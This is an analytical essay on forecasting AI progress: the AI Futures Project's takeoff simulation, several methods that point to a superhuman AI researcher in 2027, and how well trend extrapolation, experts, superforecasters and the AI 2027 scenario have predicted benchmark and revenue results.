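The AI Futures Project combines labour, compute and algorithms in a single simulation. The simulation starts with a level of effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Human and AI coding labour combine with compute to determine how many experiments a company can complete, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The experiments improve the algorithms. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, as in the growth model behind recursive self-improvement. Better algorithms and additional training compute raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

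The forecasters enter many of the inputs as ranges and run the simulation many times. The simulation also accounts for the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

This model is mechanistic, but some of its parts are extrapolations. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that in the model, AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste is normally distributed among researchers, that is the gap between the median researcher and about the best in 700. The model includes no mechanism for why taste should improve at that rate.

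In August, each forecaster ran the model with their own inputs. Even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. AI may be helping more with coding than they had assumed, or it may be better at other parts of research. There is also a serious possibility that the measurement is wrong, because the model gave the result less than a 4 percent chance and METR would not be surprised if the whole speed-up, including causes other than AI, were only a factor of 1.3. The forecasters mostly accepted METR's figure and moved their forecast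 dates.

To update the model, the forecasters kept the same input ranges and discarded simulations that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's inputs would remain. The new forecast therefore depends on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely, and whose relative probabilities they had little reason to estimate carefully.

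### Several methods that point to 2027

Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 | Extrapolation, using a quantity from the model |
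| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Extrapolation |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Extrapolation |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Extrapolation |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | During 2027 | Mechanism |
| AI Futures Model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | Mechanism |

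The first and fourth methods each give two dates because the forecasters tried different assumptions. Davidson's model assumes that AI software can keep accelerating its own improvement, so it does not show whether that will happen.

Four of the six methods are extrapolations, and they still give dates no later than mid-2028. The case for an early date therefore doesn't depend on a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed at full strength.

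The AI Futures Model gives a later date when the forecasters also require the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026, because most simulations that reach 1.7 in November grow even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. That rise is still rapid, since the part of the speed-up above 1 grows 3.5-fold, doubling about every 3.3 months.

The methods agree partly because they share data. Self-reported uplift and the automation levels come from Anthropic, and several of the other methods start from METR's estimate for the same company. If Anthropic's speed-up turns out to be closer to 1.3 than 2, several of these dates would move later. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they name METR's assessment as the most important reason. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate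 all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin uses a variant of the AI Futures Model to show how much the dates also depend on research taste. The variant separates the skill of predicting which small-scale results will hold up in larger experiments, which researchers can check fairly easily, from the skill of recognising whether a better score reflects real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, the date is February 2029. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, but AI models' weak results on work that requires judgement are a reason to take the slower one seriously.

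Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's finding as a strong reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterward. An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of compute. The faster pace at Anthropic is not a direct test of this, because the company's compute was still growing.

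## Which methods have forecast AI progress best?

Several methods now give dates around 2027 for AI that can take over AI research. One way to judge them is by how well similar methods have predicted progress in AI and in technology generally.

### Extending trends in other technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. For each technology, they went back to past dates, extended the trend of the previous few years, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They scored more than 6,000 forecasts this way.

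They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount, the drift, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year a forecaster should start from the new, lower cost and not expect a return to the old line. The size of the expected error is then:

average of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

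K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of yearly changes the forecaster used, and τ is the number of years ahead. The term τ represents future shocks, which nobody could predict even with perfect knowledge of the drift. The term τ²/m represents the error in estimating the drift, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers more years than the record. The fraction in front adjusts for estimating K from the same data. The table gives the typical error in multiples of K.

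| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

METR's record of time horizons covers about seven years. The faster trend since 2024 covers fewer than three, and the formula has no finite value for records of three years or less. Testing more models each year would not improve the estimate of the drift much, because in a random walk that estimate depends only on the first and last values in the record.

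The results also weaken the idea that a fast trend gives a precise date. Technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more. The typical yearly fluctuation was about half the average yearly improvement for transistors and about equal to it for DNA sequencing. If AI falls in that range, a three-year forecast from seven years of data will typically miss by 1.2 to 2.5 years' worth of progress. Actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because good years tended to follow good years. Allowing for this raises the range to roughly 1.7 to 3.5 years. A fast trend reduces how far a mistaken threshold shifts the forecast date, but it doesn't do the same for a mistaken rate.

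These figures may not apply to AI. They describe costs, which are easier to define than ability. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, and a forecaster does not know in advance whether a new technology will clearly improve.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, a 2017 follow-up, compared extrapolating costs over time with using Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though it adds production as a causal variable, and when one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one. Production of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts. Forecasts from effective compute and from test scores overlap in the same way for as long as compute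 keeps growing steadily.

### The forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people. Most of those who had worked on AI were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

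| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

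The median forecaster predicted benchmark scores well, though the FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24 percent while the survey was open, so some forecasters already knew about the largest jump. On Cybench, some forecasters who explained their answers had based them on how hard the test seemed instead of extending its trend.

Entrants made their largest error on revenue. Many multiplied an out-of-date starting figure by two or three, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion, which was still far too low. Cotra, who came third, made the same mistake and forecast about $17 billion, but she overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks.

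### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a project that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 experts, from computer scientists to economists, and 60 superforecasters who did well in earlier geopolitical tournaments.

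Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in his October 2026 review he scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

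His worst numerical miss was on FrontierMath. By the end of 2025, a year earlier than he had forecast, the best score had passed 32 percent, and by September 2026 it was close to the 97 percent he had expected in 2030. He was wrong partly because he misjudged the S-shaped curve that scores follow, on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

In January, Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The table combines several of them with other forecasts from Todd's review.

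| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% in September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| 50% time horizon | 24 hours (Cotra) | About 40 hours in November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (Cotra) | 166 for GPT-6 Astra |
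| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July |

Not every forecast was too low. Todd expected an 80% time horizon of six hours, which looks about right, and revenue of $225 billion, which may prove too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Cotra had thought AI probably would not be able to write a paper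 good enough for a leading mathematics journal by the end of 2026. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee progress on this scale, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Superforecasters may even have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Early in 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, by 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI had probably matched superforecasters by July. The forecasting company Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the test may reward copying market prices, since one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

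Company leaders' forecasts score worse in some other assessments. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small anonymous tracker, counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. But the tracker selects the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd's more favorable assessment could therefore still hold, at least for less extreme claims.

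Prominent sceptics have not done better. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been*, Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, a widely cited critic who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22 percent the next year. Luu had also reviewed futurists' predictions in 2022, including Ray Kurzweil's, and found both the results and the reasoning generally wrong.

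### A scenario that ran slightly fast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusual because it made dozens of dated predictions within a single account of how AI would speed up AI research. Its creators first estimated that progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, which implies that events were roughly two to five months behind the scenario after 16 months.

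The average combines errors in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that SWE-bench scores had risen much more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5 percent in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company. But AI had sped up research less than predicted, and China's government had not visibly merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario had predicted it would do by mid-2026.

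The score also depends on which predictions and comparisons are used. In August the forecasters dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. On METR's tests, the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. Ramez Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies would give a far lower score.

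Even so, *AI 2027* has been closer than most forecasts, and it missed in the opposite direction from the superforecasters. Todd points out that it described the course of events its writers thought single most likely, and that their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028. In August 2026 Lifland still thought 2030 looked like the better estimate. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

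### The long record or the recent one

Forecasters who extended trends erred mostly by choosing the wrong period of data. In early 2025, Todd could see that progress had been faster since 2024, but not whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier average. He often set his forecasts halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

Cotra's forecasts show the effect clearly because she used both kinds of record at the same time. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), she added 15.5 points, a year's gain at the recent pace, to the top score of 154, and the result has been close. For time horizons, the rate since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. In November, METR measured a horizon of about 40 hours, the top of the range she had thought likely.

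A calculation with the doubling times known in January shows how much the choice mattered. It starts from the horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Record used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 33 hours |
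| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 83 hours |

The longest record gives a figure less than half of METR's, and the shortest gives one twice as large. Forecasters can also overcorrect when they revise their forecasts. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra revised an earlier forecast and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which now looks too high.

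Farmer and Lafond's results would have favoured forecasting from the long record. In their data, forecasts improved with more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test properly. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make recent data the better guide. The rule that a longer record gives a better forecast failed for AI in 2026, but the error was not extraordinary. If the yearly growth in horizons typically varies by one doubling, which is about the same proportion of the long-run rate as in hard disks, a one-year forecast from seven years of data would typically miss by 1.3 doublings. The forecast from the longest record missed by about 1.2.

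In early 2025, data alone could not settle the choice between the long-run and recent growth rates. The horizon had grown by 1.9 doublings a year over the long record and, by METR's estimate, by 2.8 a year since 2023. If shocks are again assumed to be one doubling a year, a rate measured over T years has a standard error of 1/√T doublings a year. A difference of one doubling a year therefore takes four years to reach two standard errors, and the faster period was only a year or two old.

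Forecasters therefore needed a view about causes. Those who thought reinforcement learning was a lasting new source of progress had reason to trust the recent trend, while those who thought it was a one-time expansion had reason to expect a slowdown. But causal views were not reliably right either. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but had come to expect it to be considerably faster. He had also thought that horizons would be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

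In spring 2026 Todd faced the same choice again, when Claude Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two. He considered four possible explanations: the result was a fluke, Anthropic had increased training compute by an amount it could not repeat, AI was learning general skills that make long tasks easier, or AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He favoured the first two, which implied that progress would not stay that fast. He expected something like AGI in three to four years if the old trend held, and in one to two years if progress was accelerating. METR has since concluded that Anthropic's progress did speed up and that AI was probably the main reason. Todd had thought AI's effect on research was too weak to explain the jump.

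Fully mechanistic models have had a mixed record too. Early hardware forecasts predicted computing power well but not when human-level machines would follow. The biological anchors model gave a central date that now looks too late, and the AI Futures Model assigned a low probability to the speed-up its developers now accept. For forecasts about a year ahead, extending the recent trend has worked best, provided the forecaster had at least two or three years of data. Knowing what causes progress has been more useful for choosing which trend to extend than for replacing the trend.

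### How much the record proves

The fact that seven forecasts were too low is limited evidence that the next ones will be too, because the errors may share a cause. Mathematics, programming and time horizons improved together, largely because developers found out how to train reasoning models, and revenue grew partly because the models got better. If the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all seven would be too low would be 1 in 128, but if one cause explains all seven errors, the chance is closer to 1 in 2.

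Forecasts have also been too optimistic. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too fast. Expert optimism is common in other fields. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were about three times too low for decades. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions, so the advantage Todd gives experts over superforecasters may not last.

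A more basic limit is that nearly all the forecasts settled so far concern test results and revenue. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the 2025 results than people who expected them later. The two groups can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagreed in this way in 2025, when Erdil's dates were decades later than Lifland's.

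It is too early to check most forecasts about the disputed steps. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a survey in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic makes both probabilities look low, but does not settle the question.

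Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters put it at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. Anthropic made a prediction that can be checked sooner, that "powerful AI", its term for something close to human-level machine intelligence, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* gave that about a 6 percent chance.
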